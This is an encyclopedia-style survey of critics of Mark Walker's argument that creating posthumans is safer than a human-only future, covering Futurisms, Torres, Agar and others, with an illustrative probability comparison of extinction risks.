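# Critics of Mark Walker's case for posthuman successors and radical enhancement

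## Walker's argument that creating posthumans is the safest course

Mark Walker is a philosopher at New Mexico State University who writes about using technology to enhance human capacities. In his essay "Ship of Fools" (2009) he argues that humanity's best chance of surviving its own technology is to create beings smarter and more virtuous than itself.

Transhumanism, in Walker's usage, is the view that we can and ought to use technology to improve human biology, to the point of creating posthumans. A posthuman is a being whose capacities so far exceed the human range that it may count as a new kind, or in Walker's words "a new genus". The philosopher Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, keeps the word "transhuman" for the stage between human and posthuman. In his essay's opening, which the religious magazine First Things reprinted in *Saving Humanity, One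 Chip at a Time?*, Walker names intelligence, mood, lifespan and virtue as likely targets, on the assumption that all of them have deep roots in biology. He claims there that we morally ought to create posthumans, without predicting that they will come.

Bioconservatives reject that claim. They oppose using biotechnology to alter human nature, though they usually accept medical treatment. One of them, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, called transhumanism the most dangerous idea in the world. Walker's essay came out of a quarrel between the two camps. As Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus* recounts, the Metanexus Institute published a uniformly critical special issue on transhumanism in its online magazine in June 2008. Several transhumanists thought it misrepresented them, and a second issue in February 2009 published their response. Gregory Hansell and William Grassie reprinted "Ship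 of Fools" in their 2011 collection *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics*.

That origin explains the essay's narrow aim, which is to answer a single objection, that transhumanism is an ill-advised experiment exposing everyone to unnecessary risk. Walker mentions but sets aside a direct argument for posthumans, that if intellect and virtue are worth having, more of them is better. He rests his whole case on a comparison of risks, arguing that the experiment is dangerous but that declining it is more dangerous.

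### Destructive power in small hands

Walker's first premise is that the power to destroy civilization is spreading from states to small groups and individuals, above all through biotechnology. Such technology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both peaceful and destructive ends. For example, the技technique for altering a virus to carry a vaccine is broadly the same as the one for altering a virus to kill. The computer scientist Bill Joy had made the general point in 2000, in a passage quoted by Verdoux (2009) in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*. He argued that nuclear weapons need large facilities and rare materials, whereas the new technologies put catastrophic accidents and abuses "within the reach of individuals or small groups", who may need only knowledge.

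The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, ran a post about Walker's essay. In a comment under the post, a hostile reader described Walker's chosen scenario as a malevolent "biohacker", an amateur genetic engineer, who makes a virus that wipes out humanity, or two viruses to make sure. The reader complained that Walker had not tried to find out how serious the danger was, for instance by consulting a range of experts.

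The complaint has some force, since Walker needs more than the mere possibility of such an attack. He writes of "a high probability that a human-only future will end in extinction". Others who studied the risk of extinction at the time were also pessimistic. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) observed that our species has survived volcanoes and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years, and thought the most severe risks of this century would come from expected technologies, including designed viruses. Verdoux collects three estimates. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five hundred years at 30 per cent, Bostrom put the chance of self-annihilation in the next hundred years at 25 per cent or more, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave intelligent life even odds of surviving the century.

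These figures are individuals' judgments, and they cover different periods. Bostrom himself warned of publication bias, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them. Verdoux also reads Bostrom's list of 23 categories of existential risk, compared with one or two before 1945, as a 12- to 23-fold increase within a century. But a longer list of dangers does not by itself mean a higher total probability. Categories can be divided as finely as one likes, and four of the 23 are catch-alls for something unforeseen. It seems fair to grant Walker that the danger is real and comes mostly from technology. That it has a "high probability" is a further claim, and much of what follows depends on it.

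Walker is also inconsistent about what he fears. He refers to the extinction of civilization in his subtitle, to a human future ending in extinction in his summary, and to "the end of civilization" elsewhere. Human extinction and the end of civilization are different losses, since a plague that ended civilization might leave millions of survivors who could rebuild. Later writers use the more careful term "existential risks", which ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, defines as threats of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. By that definition, a world in which humans have died out but posthumans flourish need not count as a catastrophe.

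### The case against relinquishment

Walker considers three policies. The first, relinquishment, means giving up a whole field of dangerous technology, including its tools and knowledge. The second, which he calls steady-as-she-goes, means developing technology for the world while leaving human nature unaltered. The third is to create posthumans. Torres (2009), in *Rational Capitulationism*, credits Walker with the pair of terms that separates them. Relinquishment gives up some "world-engineering", steady-as-she-goes keeps world-engineering and forbids "person-engineering", and transhumanism pursues both. (Torres and Verdoux are one author: the paper signed Philippe Verdoux is Torres's own, and should not count as a second opinion.)

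Walker's first argument against relinquishment is that halting research would not be enough. Complete immunity from the harms of genetic engineering would require destroying the tools and knowledge that already exist, and he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do that. He compares the attempt to alcohol prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because everyone knew how to brew and could find the simple equipment. Walker thinks biohacking became possible because the knowledge and equipment it requires were similarly available.

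His second argument is that relinquishment has to be global, because a ban in one country leaves the danger in place elsewhere. But a country with advanced genetic technology will not disarm without good assurance that every other country is disarming too, and the others are waiting for the same assurance. Walker calls this "the usual disarmament impasse".

Verdoux accepts both arguments and adds that a moratorium would drive the work underground, and that amateurs with powerful tools are more worrying than professionals in a controlled laboratory. Verdoux also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who feared that enforcing such a ban would require a totalitarian state.

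The comparison with brewing understates Walker's case in one way, because a government can tolerate some illegal gin but not even one successful attack of the kind he describes. But it overstates his case in another, because brewing needs a bucket and some yeast, while making a virus that could kill everyone presumably needs much more. Walker also targets an extreme version of the policy. No safety measure, including his own, meets the standard of "completely immune". Joy proposed moratoria on particular lines of research, and even Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. A partial ban that kept the most dangerous methods scarce for some decades would lower the risk without eliminating it, and neither the brewing comparison nor the impasse shows that such a ban must fail.

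### Fukuyama and steady-as-she-goes

Walker uses Fukuyama as his example of the steady-as-she-goes view, though Fukuyama argues from equality and says little about survival. Political liberalism gives all people equal rights even though they differ greatly in strength, talent and intelligence, so it needs a justification for treating them as equals. According to Verdoux's summary of *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama finds that justification in an essence that all humans share and that makes each of them a moral being with inherent value. Technologies that modify this essence would remove the basis for equal rights, so on this view it is permissible to engineer the world but not persons.

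The argument deserves more respect than transhumanists tend to give it. The worry is strongest if enhancement works, because some people would then be superior in the capacities that might otherwise serve as a fallback basis for equal rights. The argument does not assume that posthumans will be cruel. One can doubt that such an essence exists, and the introduction to *H±* treats a fixed human nature as an idea that no longer applies.

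Walker objects that Fukuyama "says nothing about how we are to address the dual-use problem". This objection does not depend on whether Fukuyama is right about the essence. If every government banned person-engineering, laboratories would still alter microbes, crops and viruses for peaceful purposes, and the knowledge they produced would still be available to anyone who wanted to end civilization. The ban would protect the basis of equal rights but leave the people who hold those rights as exposed as before. According to the same reader of The New Atlantis, Walker also argues that suppressing human engineering would lead to clandestine attempts, which would be more dangerous than open ones.

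This criticism of Fukuyama's policy seems right, but it does not show that the essence argument is false. If person-engineering would undermine equal rights, Walker would still have to show that the lives his proposal saves justify that harm. Fukuyama does not discuss dual use, but a steady-as-she-goes policy could still address it. A government could leave human nature alone and still require licences for work on dangerous pathogens, or fund defences against them. Verdoux mentions one such strategy, differential development, which means building protective technologies ahead of the threats they are meant to counter, but doubts that it would cover unforeseen dangers.

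The dual-use problem also applies to Walker's own proposal, because creating posthumans requires advanced genetic engineering, the field he fears most. An engineered child takes some twenty years to grow up, and until then ordinary humans remain in charge of the same spreading knowledge. Verdoux concedes that the transhumanist programme would "by all accounts increase the likelihood of self-annihilation", and defends it only because he thinks the alternatives would increase it more.

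### Why posthumans might be safer

Walker admits that the third policy could turn out very badly. Szymański, in *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?* ("The most dangerous idea in the world?"), a Polish review of the 2011 collection, reports that Walker classes transhumanism as a social experiment, along with industrialization, the Stalinist attempt to make a "new man" and European colonialism. The good outcome is a better society, built by beings with qualities that no human has. In the bad outcome, these beings make the Earth a hell and start a war that destroys all life on it. Walker compares the policy to Russian roulette but still recommends it.

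Walker uses two premises to support this argument. One is that the downside is limited, because posthumans "probably won't have much more capacity for evil" than humans already have or soon will. He writes that we have "almost hit the wall", since people can already destroy civilization and could do little worse.

But this claim is about how much harm an agent could do, and Walker has to compare how likely the harm is. Two people may each own a gun that can kill, but one may be far more likely to fire it and hit the target. Vicious posthumans, being cleverer than vicious humans, might succeed at a plot that humans would fail at. So the chance of extinction could rise steeply even if extinction is the worst possible outcome.

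Walker's other premise is that the best candidates to lead civilization through the danger are "the brightest and most virtuous: posthumans". He holds that fears about the misuse of technology come down to fears about stupidity, which causes accidents, and viciousness, which causes attacks, and that the remedies are intelligence and virtue. He addresses how virtue might be engineered in a separate proposal, the Genetic Virtue Project. Verdoux likes the part of the argument about intelligence, reasoning that knowledge has grown faster than any one person's grasp of it, so a main obstacle to guarding against the worst scenarios is cognitive.

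Walker's argument depends heavily on the word "lead". A wise posthuman adviser may help a government make fewer foolish decisions, but the biohacker in Walker's scenario takes no advice from anyone. To stop him, posthumans would have to govern or police, or at least out-invent him. The reader in The New Atlantis asked why the most intelligent and good people do not run the world today, and why they would be more likely to do so if technology had made them. Walker needs some answer to this to support his premise about leadership.

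### What the conclusion needs

Four quantities make the comparison explicit. Let *h* be the risk of extinction in a human-only future. Let *p* be the chance that posthumans turn out wise and good, *r* the risk of extinction if they do, and *f* the risk if they do not. All the risks must cover the same period and the same loss, and *r* and *f* must include the years before any posthuman is in a position to help. Creating posthumans is the safer course if

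*p·r* + (1 − *p*)·*f* < *h*.

When *f* is larger than *r*, this is the same as requiring that *p* exceed (*f* − *h*) / (*f* − *r*).

If *r* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.6, *p* must exceed 0.2 when *h* is 0.5, and 0.7 when *h* is 0.25. These numbers are illustrative and not Walker's, but they show how strongly the verdict depends on "high probability". Rees's estimate, used as *h*, gives the first result and Bostrom's gives the second. Leslie's 30 per cent would require *p* above 0.6, ignoring his longer period. If a human-only future carried a risk of 0.1 or less, no value of *p* would be high enough, since even good posthumans would be no safer than humans alone.

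The premise about the ceiling on evil bears on *f*. If Walker had shown that bad posthumans are no likelier than humans to cause extinction, *f* would equal *h*, and any chance of good posthumans would favour creating them, provided *r* was below *h*. This is probably why he finds the gamble attractive. But a ceiling on the size of the harm does not determine *f*. With *f* at 0.9 and *r* still at 0.1, the required *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when *h* is 0.5, and from 0.7 to just over 0.8 when *h* is 0.25.

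*h* must be the risk under the best policy open to a humanity that stays human. Walker keeps that figure high by rejecting relinquishment and steady-as-she-goes, but his objections apply mainly to a total ban and to a policy with no plan for dual use. Suppose a mixture of partial bans and better defences cut *h* from 0.5 to 0.25. With *r* and *f* as in the first example, and no new evidence about posthumans, the chance of good posthumans that Walker needs would rise from one in five to seven in ten.

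## Objections that posthumans would replace humanity, not rescue it

The fullest reply to Walker by name is a post on Futurisms, a blog of The New Atlantis. The blogger raises four objections, which concern different parts of the comparison between *h*, the risk of extinction in a human-only future, and *r* and *f*, the risks if posthumans turn out well or badly. Bill McKibben's *Enough* (2003), a book against human engineering, also discusses Walker, but it addresses his earlier ideas about larger brains and engineered virtue. It came out six years before "Ship of Fools," which contains his argument about survival.

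### Whether Walker assumes success

The blogger suspects Walker of offering a "mere tautology", that if transhumanists manage to make smarter and more virtuous beings, those beings will do smarter and more virtuous things. This is true but gives nobody a reason to try to make them. In terms of the inequality, the blogger is accusing Walker of setting *p*, the chance that posthumans turn out wise and good, at 1.

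Walker allows for failure when he compares his own proposal to Russian roulette, so he doesn't assume that it will succeed. The blogger half concedes this by saying only that the essay "might appear" tautological "at one level". Walker still has to give readers a reason to think that *p* is high enough, but this lack of evidence doesn't make his argument circular.

The charge of tautology also makes Walker's argument look safer than it is. It is close to a truism that virtuous beings act virtuously, but *r* depends on the substantial claim that their actions would stop an amateur with a virus. Torres (2010), in *On Why It Might Be Wise To Think More About Wisdom*, gave one reason to doubt this while still sympathetic to transhumanism. Torres cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who pointed out that average intelligence scores have risen in most of the world while the world seems no more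 secure. This is weak evidence about posthumans, because the rise was tiny compared with what Walker has in mind, and dangerous technology spread over the same decades. Torres concludes only that intelligence may be necessary for wisdom but does not guarantee it, and that a society of "evil geniuses" would be no improvement. Walker can accept both points, since he asks for virtue as well as intelligence.

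Timing is a harder problem for Walker. The reader who complained about the biohacker scenario also thought it very unlikely that anyone would engineer a significantly more intelligent human in the foreseeable future. Meanwhile, the reader said, machines would certainly become more intelligent, and people could use them to extend their own intelligence. Machines have since become more intelligent, and nobody has yet engineered a posthuman. If posthumans arrive late, humanity faces most of the danger without them, whichever policy it chooses. If *h* is 0.5 and 0.4 of that 0.5 falls before any posthuman can help, *r* cannot be lower than 0.4. With *f* at 0.6, *p* would then have to exceed 0.5, compared with 0.2 when *r* is 0.1.

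### Saving civilization without saving the species

The blogger next objects that posthumans would not lead human civilization through its perils, because they would replace it with something "new and radically different". First Things made a similar point after quoting Walker's opening: "Apparently, the only way to save humanity is to get rid of it ourselves."

Neither objection disputes Walker's probabilities. Both dispute what he counts as a loss, and here some later terminology helps. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which our species disappears and leaves no successors. If genetic engineers produced a posthuman species and the remaining humans then died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. (Torres had earlier used the words differently.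 In comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal" meant that we leave no successors, and "phyletic" extinction meant that our species becomes a posthuman one.)

In a human-only future the two losses coincide because there are no successors, so *h* is the same for both, but *r* differs. Suppose that good posthumans have a 0.1 risk of final extinction, and that if they avoid it, *Homo sapiens* still has a one-in-four chance of dying out while they survive. The risk of terminal extinction is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.325. Keeping *f* at 0.6 is generous to Walker, because bad posthumans might displace humans too. When *h* is 0.5, the required *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.36. When *h* is 0.25, no value of *p* is high enough, because even good posthumans would put our species in more danger than humans would face alone.

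So a good deal depends on how likely displacement is and on whether it matters. Walker's defenders can say something about each.

Torres allows that humans and posthumans might coexist, but the examples offered are of posthumans keeping us in pens like sheep or in their homes like dogs. Beings who kept people in pens would not be virtuous, so Walker can count that outcome, and any massacre, as a failure of the experiment, which *f* already covers. *r* would then cover only a peaceful decline, in which parents choose enhanced children for a few generations until no unenhanced people are left.

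Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates the process of "Going Extinct" from the state of "Being Extinct". The process is bad if it kills people or makes them suffer, but a peaceful decline need not do either. The usual argument that the state is bad comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future people from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that there would be 500 trillion future people if humanity survived another ten million years. But Parfit's argument gives no reason to regret the loss of *Homo sapiens* if posthumans live those future lives instead. An opponent of peaceful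 replacement has to find value in our species itself or in ways of life that only humans can have. Nicholas Agar does the latter.

Some transhumanists go further and argue that the loss would lie in refusing to change. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Another philosopher, Derek Shiller, argued in 2017 that we may have a strong moral reason to replace our species with artificial creatures that have better lives. The retort in First Things applies much better to Shiller than to Walker, because Shiller's proposal includes our extinction. Walker fears a "human-only future", and the alternative could well be a future that humans share with others.

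That phrase appears in the passage that First Things quoted, so Walker has a partial answer. But the same passage describes improving human nature until it yields a new genus. This suggests that humans will turn into posthumans rather than live beside them, so the passage offers no assurance to anyone who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive.

The blogger worried more about civilization than about the species, and thought posthumans would replace our civilization "if proponents of 'the Singularity' are correct". Those proponents expect greater-than-human intelligence to transform the world abruptly, but Walker's case does not depend on that view. Engineered children would grow up over decades among human parents, learning human languages and inheriting human institutions, and their civilization might be no stranger to us than ours would be to a medieval peasant. That continuity is not certain,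 but its possibility is enough to defeat the claim that posthumans must end civilization.

### Virtue that humans might not recognize

The blogger argues that even if posthumans are good, humans may be unable to tell, just as a cat doesn't know that her owner limits her food for the cat's own good. In the blogger's view, we call certain traits virtues because of the kind of beings we are, and posthumans would by definition be a different kind.

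The cat is better off for her diet, so benevolence can protect those who do not recognize it. But if good and bad posthumans look alike to us, we cannot tell whether the gamble is succeeding, and so cannot know when to stop the experiment or whether to hand over power. People might also resist measures that would save them. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, quoted in the magazine Reason, were not writing about Walker, but they feared that ordinary humans would strike first at posthumans they saw as a threat. Such a conflict could raise *r* even if the posthumans meant well.

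The objection could also mean that posthumans would be virtuous only by posthuman standards. This reading is more serious because *p* would then be the probability of something humans have no reason to want. Torres calls the result normative extinction, in which we leave successors who lack something they ought to have.

Walker can reply that his programme aims at familiar virtues such as truthfulness, justice and caring. His argument about survival requires even less, only beings who do not destroy civilization and who restrain those who would. Humans could recognize such beings by their behaviour, at least over time. Agreement on a fuller standard would be difficult. Sternberg defines wisdom as a balance among several interests in pursuit of a common good. He leaves the balance to depend on a person's values and endorses no particular set, so an engineer who wanted to build wisdom would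 have to choose one.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

The blogger thinks Walker shows a failure of imagination when he claims that we have "almost hit the wall" in our capacity for evil. Neuroscience may open "new avenues for pain and degradation", and some transhumanists want to remake nature itself, which the blogger considers a far greater wrong than an oil spill.

The inequality counts only extinction, so a world in which vicious posthumans kept everyone alive and in agony would count as a success. Suppose instead that extinction is a loss of 1 and lasting torment a loss of 10, and that bad posthumans bring a 5 per cent chance of torment on top of their 0.6 risk of extinction. Their expected loss is then 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. With *r* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.5, the required *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Humans might also create such a world without posthumans, since the blogger's worry begins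 with neuroscience on its present course. If a human-only future carried a 2 per cent chance of torment, its expected loss would be 0.7 and the required *p* would fall to 0.4. The numbers are invented, but a small chance of something much worse than extinction can outweigh a large difference in the chance of survival.

This is the most damaging of the blogger's four objections. Walker's only answer is his premise that the downside is limited, which assumes the point in dispute and is hard to reconcile with the hell on Earth he describes as the bad outcome.

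### Whether elimination covers all the options

The blogger concludes that Walker is "doubling down": humans have managed things badly and might also do a bad job of creating posthumans, but Walker thinks anything else would be as bad or worse. This is reasonable if the alternatives really are worse. Torres, writing as Philippe Verdoux, tried to show that they are, and called the resulting position "rational capitulationism".

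The argument's premises are that transhumanism would raise the likelihood of self-annihilation and that the alternatives would "almost certainly" raise it more. The conclusion is that anyone who wants to minimize the increase should choose transhumanism. Verdoux considers three alternatives: relinquishing whole fields of technology, steady-as-she-goes, and anarcho-primitivism, which would return humanity to its way of life before farming.

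Verdoux treats the primitivists with more respect than most transhumanists do, and cites anthropological evidence that health declined when people took up agriculture. Verdoux rejects primitivism because hunting, gathering and fishing could not feed anything like the present population, so the transition would cause suffering that Verdoux finds "too morally repugnant" to contemplate. That is a good reason, but it does not support the second premise. Foragers cannot engineer viruses, so a primitivist world might well have a lower risk of self-annihilation than a posthuman one. If Verdoux can reject an option on moral grounds, critics may raise moral objections to transhumanism too, including Fukuyama's worry about equal rights and the possible loss of our species.

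The case against the other two alternatives is mostly that they would be hard to enforce. In a shorter companion piece, Torres calls a ban on a whole field, or on all person-engineering, "entirely implausible". But a policy can be hard to enforce without being more dangerous than the alternatives. Verdoux's argument that bans drive research underground does concern danger, but it applies most strongly to total bans.

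The list also omits most of the options governments would actually consider. Verdoux remarks in a note that relinquishment comes in degrees, yet the argument rules out only the more sweeping versions. It leaves open licensing dangerous work, slowing development and giving protective technologies a head start. Torres published two views of protective technologies in the same month. Writing as Verdoux, Torres maintains in a note that the world will grow more dangerous even with such defences. In a note to the companion piece, Torres concedes that defensive technologies might develop as fast as the risks, and well enough to avert disaster, and explains having deliberately focused on the causes of risk rather than the remedies. If defences might keep pace with the risks, "almost certainly" is much too strong.

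A defender of Walker could answer that humanity should pursue both regulation and posthumans, since the two are compatible. But by Verdoux's first premise, creating posthumans brings its own dangers, and the benefits would have to outweigh them in a world that regulation had already made safer. The benefits Verdoux describes come from neural implants, tissue grafts and drugs that improve thinking. Modest versions of these might help human scientists guard against catastrophe without anyone creating a new kind of being.

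Verdoux's pessimism also creates a problem for the elimination argument, which works only if the future is dangerous enough to destroy humans but not posthumans. The paper raises the possibility of an "existential risk singularity", a point at which new dangers multiply so fast that they "virtually guarantee" the destruction of our species or its posthuman descendants. If that happened, *r* would be close to 1, and creating posthumans would save nobody.

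### Torres's turn against transhumanism

Torres described the 2009 endorsement as tentative and later abandoned it. The 2023 article presents transhumanism as the backbone of a group of ideologies that are influential among technology executives and treat *Homo sapiens* as "nothing more than a springboard" to the next stage of evolution. By 2025 Torres was arguing that the goal of creating posthumanity could count as a form of "pro-extinctionism", the view that our species should go extinct. Torres reasoned that *Homo sapiens* "would likely not survive" in a world that posthumans ruled.

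Neither article names Walker, and the label fits him only loosely. A person can accept a danger to the species in order to save civilization without believing that the species should die out. Torres also gives little argument for the prediction about human survival, and two years earlier had allowed that coexistence was possible. But if the prediction is right, Walker's policy would probably end our species whatever he intends, and the objection in First Things would be correct about the result.

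Between 2009 and 2025, Torres mainly changed which loss to try to prevent. Verdoux worried about the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which posthumans would continue, while the later Torres asks what becomes of *Homo sapiens*. In the later articles, Torres does not revisit the claim that every alternative is more dangerous, so a reader who cares only about final extinction could accept the new distinctions and still favour Walker's policy.

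Such a reader would still need a figure for *h*. Torres still takes the danger seriously, and in 2025 cited estimates of roughly 16 to 30 per cent for human extinction this century. If *r* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.6, *p* must exceed 0.6 at the higher estimate and 0.88 at the lower.

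## Agar's case against radical enhancement, and whether it reaches Walker

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that humans should refuse to become posthuman. His four main targets are Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, Bostrom, and the sociologist James Hughes. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) points out that this leaves out many other transhumanists, some of whom disagree sharply with the four. Walker is not one of the four, so the book's arguments apply to him only where he shares their premises. He and Agar did argue directly about uploading (copying a mind into a computer).

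In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Agar defended parents who want to enhance their future children, and he still approves of what he calls moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He objects to radical enhancement, which raises abilities "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, gives Agar's benchmarks: the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt, and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Engineering a child to match Einstein would be moderate enhancement, while far surpassing him would be radical. The posthumans Walker wants would clearly require radical enhancement.

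### What humans would lose

Agar's best-known premise is species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of life are valuable for members of one species but not another. He also argues that radical enhancement would probably turn us into a different species, and that humans should judge their options by human values. He concludes that we should reject radical enhancement because we would give up much that we rightly care about.

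The premise about species is the weakest. Agar defines a species by who can and will breed with whom, and he expects the barrier between humans and posthumans to be mostly psychological. *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao 2016) recounts his example of a human who travels to the posthuman future and posts a dating profile there. Agar predicts that humans and posthumans would not find each other's profiles appealing. Blackford doubts that this barrier would be greater than those that already separate people of different cultures and classes. Bronstein notes that a definition based on breeding may become obsolete once most reproduction happens in a petri dish. She suggests defining a species by "a common act of social reproduction" instead. Her definition preserves Agar's point about values, but it also helps Walker, because engineered children raised by human parents in human institutions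 might well count as members of our species.

Agar doesn't need the species premise, though, because he describes three kinds of alienation that don't require a new species: from our own commitments, from our children if they are enhanced and we are not, and from athletes and others who show us the limits of human achievement. Bronstein finds this part of his case convincing. She doubts Bostrom's expectation that posthumans will go on enjoying chess and quantum physics, since few humans she knows take much joy in eating ants off a stick, as chimpanzees do.

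Falao accuses Agar of circularity, arguing that being human is no reason to stay human. Blackford similarly argues that human values need not include the value of remaining human, and that frustration with our limits may be part of our nature. The charge of circularity would succeed against someone who wanted to preserve humanity merely because it is what we are. But a father who refuses a pill because it would stop him loving his daughter is not reasoning in a circle, since his reason is one he holds now and it concerns her.

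However, this defence narrows Agar's conclusion to enhancements that would weaken such attachments, and he has to show which ones would. Greater intelligence might weaken them if it made family life seem dull. But Walker also wants to enhance caring, and doing so might make the father love his daughter more.

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar relies more on how enhancement changes the person who chooses it than he did in his earlier book, which McBain (2014) describes as largely a survey of the views it criticizes. He develops two ideas that do not depend on species boundaries. The first is transformative change, which alters people so much that they have good reason to value their experiences and achievements differently afterwards. The second is the anthropocentric ideal, a policy of judging enhancements by human standards and not simply by how far they raise a capacity. By those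 standards, an enhancement can be too large even if it works exactly as intended.

Transformative change can alter a person's values, so a choice that was bad by her old values might delight her once she has new ones. It is unclear which judgment should count. Blackford replies that people face this puzzle all the time, for instance when they have children or train as doctors, and that our present values already include some openness to being changed. He thinks radical enhancement is different because nobody has done it. A medical student can watch doctors and get some idea of what she will become. The first posthumans would have no such models, and Blackford compares their choice to a high-risk adventure.

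Blackford concludes that we should reach radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, taking stock as we go. This seems a better response to the unknown than Agar's outright refusal, but it is a problem for Walker too, because Blackford says the work will take more than one generation and Walker wants posthumans in time to deal with a danger that is already growing.

### Whether posthumans would respect humans

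Agar also worries about what would happen to people who decline enhancement. He holds that moral truths depend partly on the psychology of those who judge, so posthumans may have a morality unlike ours. According to Falao, Agar considers two forms this morality could take. If it is a contract among self-interested parties, humans will have less and less to offer and will receive fewer rights. If it aims at the best overall consequences, posthumans might sacrifice humans for some greater good, much as researchers now use rhesus monkeys. Agar concludes that we should not let posthumans come into existence, because humans would be in danger either way.

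Hughes hoped to prevent posthumans from dominating humans by basing citizenship on personhood, which he attributes to any self-aware being with desires and plans for the future. Agar answers that chimpanzees meet that test, yet we destroy their habitats and experiment on them. This is good evidence of how humans treat weaker beings, but Walker can accept it, since he thinks human virtue is too low and wants to raise it. Agar replies that nobody knows how to do that. Adding transistors increases computing power, but he sees no comparable way to improve a being's morals. If Agar is right about this, Walker has no reply to the danger of domination, because his case depends on posthumans being good as well as clever.

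Agar's argument is stronger against some kinds of posthuman than others. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), Agar sees little chance of a stable social compact between humans whose powers stay the same and machine minds whose powers grow exponentially. He allows that Hughes's principles might work where the gap is moderate and fairly constant. Genetically engineered people would not get cleverer every year, so a compact with them looks more feasible, at least if each generation were only somewhat more capable than the last.

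Agar proposes banning radical enhancement, which he prefers to making it compulsory for everyone. He anticipates the charge of racism and calls his attitude "mere existential prejudice", meaning that it prevents a group from existing without hurting any existing member of it. That seems a fair answer regarding the posthumans who would never be born, but it does not address Walker's complaint that a ban would hurt existing humans by leaving them without protection.

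Bronstein adds an objection about justice. The world's poorest people cannot get treatment for malaria, and she expects they would not get enhancement either. Helping to bring about posthumanity would then condemn identifiable populations to elimination. This is a serious objection to a future in which the rich become posthuman and the poor die out. But an engineered plague would also kill the poor, so she would still have to compare the two dangers.

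### Whether anyone could survive becoming posthuman

Walker (2008) raised a difficulty himself in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, two years before *Humanity's End*. He starts from a remark of Aristotle's. If we want the best for a friend, it seems we should wish for him to become a god. But a god would no longer be the man he was, so we would be wishing for a god to replace him. Walker applies this to himself. If he would not survive becoming posthuman, then wishing for it would be wishing for his own destruction.

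Whether a person survives radical enhancement matters because many people defend enhancement as an exercise of rights over one's own body. My right to change myself covers only changes I survive. If becoming posthuman would destroy me, I could consent only to dying and having my body reused to make someone else. Walker imagines grafting fetal neurons into the brain of an adult volunteer in one experiment and engineering an embryo to grow a larger brain in another. The first seems more acceptable because the adult agrees to it. On Aristotle's reasoning, the adult's consent doesn't make it more acceptable, since both experiments create a new person who never agreed to anything.

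Walker gives three replies, which he presents as hints and not as a finished theory:

- A flesh-eating disease slowly destroys a man's body, and Martian scientists replace each part, including the neurons, with a device that does the same job. He seems to be the same person at the end although he is no longer biologically human. So survival may not require membership of our species.
- Aristotle's example may get some of its force from the assumption that the friend changes in an instant. If he grew wiser over decades, we might say that he had survived, as we say of an infant who becomes an adult.
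- Even sudden change may be survivable. Walker imagines the Lamarkians, whose newborns turn into adults overnight at two days old, with a full command of their language and culture. It would be odd to tell them that every baby dies on its second night.

The first two replies make it plausible that a person could survive radical enhancement. The Lamarkians help less, because a two-day-old has no projects or attachments to lose. None of the three replies answers Agar's worry about alienation, because a mother who changed slowly enough to survive might still end up not caring about her children. Agar suspects that most parents would find that prospect as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect their children.

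The identity objection also threatens only part of Walker's programme. He notes that whether anyone has a right to become posthuman is a separate question from whether it is permissible to create a posthuman. His argument about extinction requires only that creating posthumans is permissible.

Agar's case against uploading concerns survival too. He calls it Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book that told him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to the ones he received. People outside would think the room understood Chinese, but Searle would understand none of it. He concluded that computers, which also manipulate symbols by rules, can't think. If Kurzweil is right that they can, people who upload themselves get a longer life and far greater intellect. If Searle is right, they die and leave behind a machine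 that is not conscious. Those who refuse survive in either case, and can still enjoy any enhancement that leaves the brain intact. Agar argues that even someone 80 per cent sure that computers can think should refuse to upload.

Whether uploading is a good bet depends on the value of a successful upload's life as well as the 20 per cent chance of death. If death counts as 0 and a long, moderately enhanced biological life as 1, uploading is the better bet when a successful upload's life is worth more than 1.25. Agar has to argue that it is worth less, and he offers two reasons. The first is that we have few desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy, just as most of us would not value $100 million a hundred times as much as $1 million. The second is that a vast intellect might stop us caring about what we now love. The first reason shows that the gain is smaller than Kurzweil suggests,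 but hardly that it is under a quarter. Agar's case therefore depends largely on the second, which is the alienation argument again. IEET summarizes a different complaint from the philosopher Neil Levy, that the principle of rational choice behind the wager fails to guide action.

Walker suggested an exception for people with a terminal illness, who may have little to lose by uploading. Agar accepted this and thanked Walker for it in a note, but he expects life-extending medicine to arrive before uploading, which would leave few people in that position.

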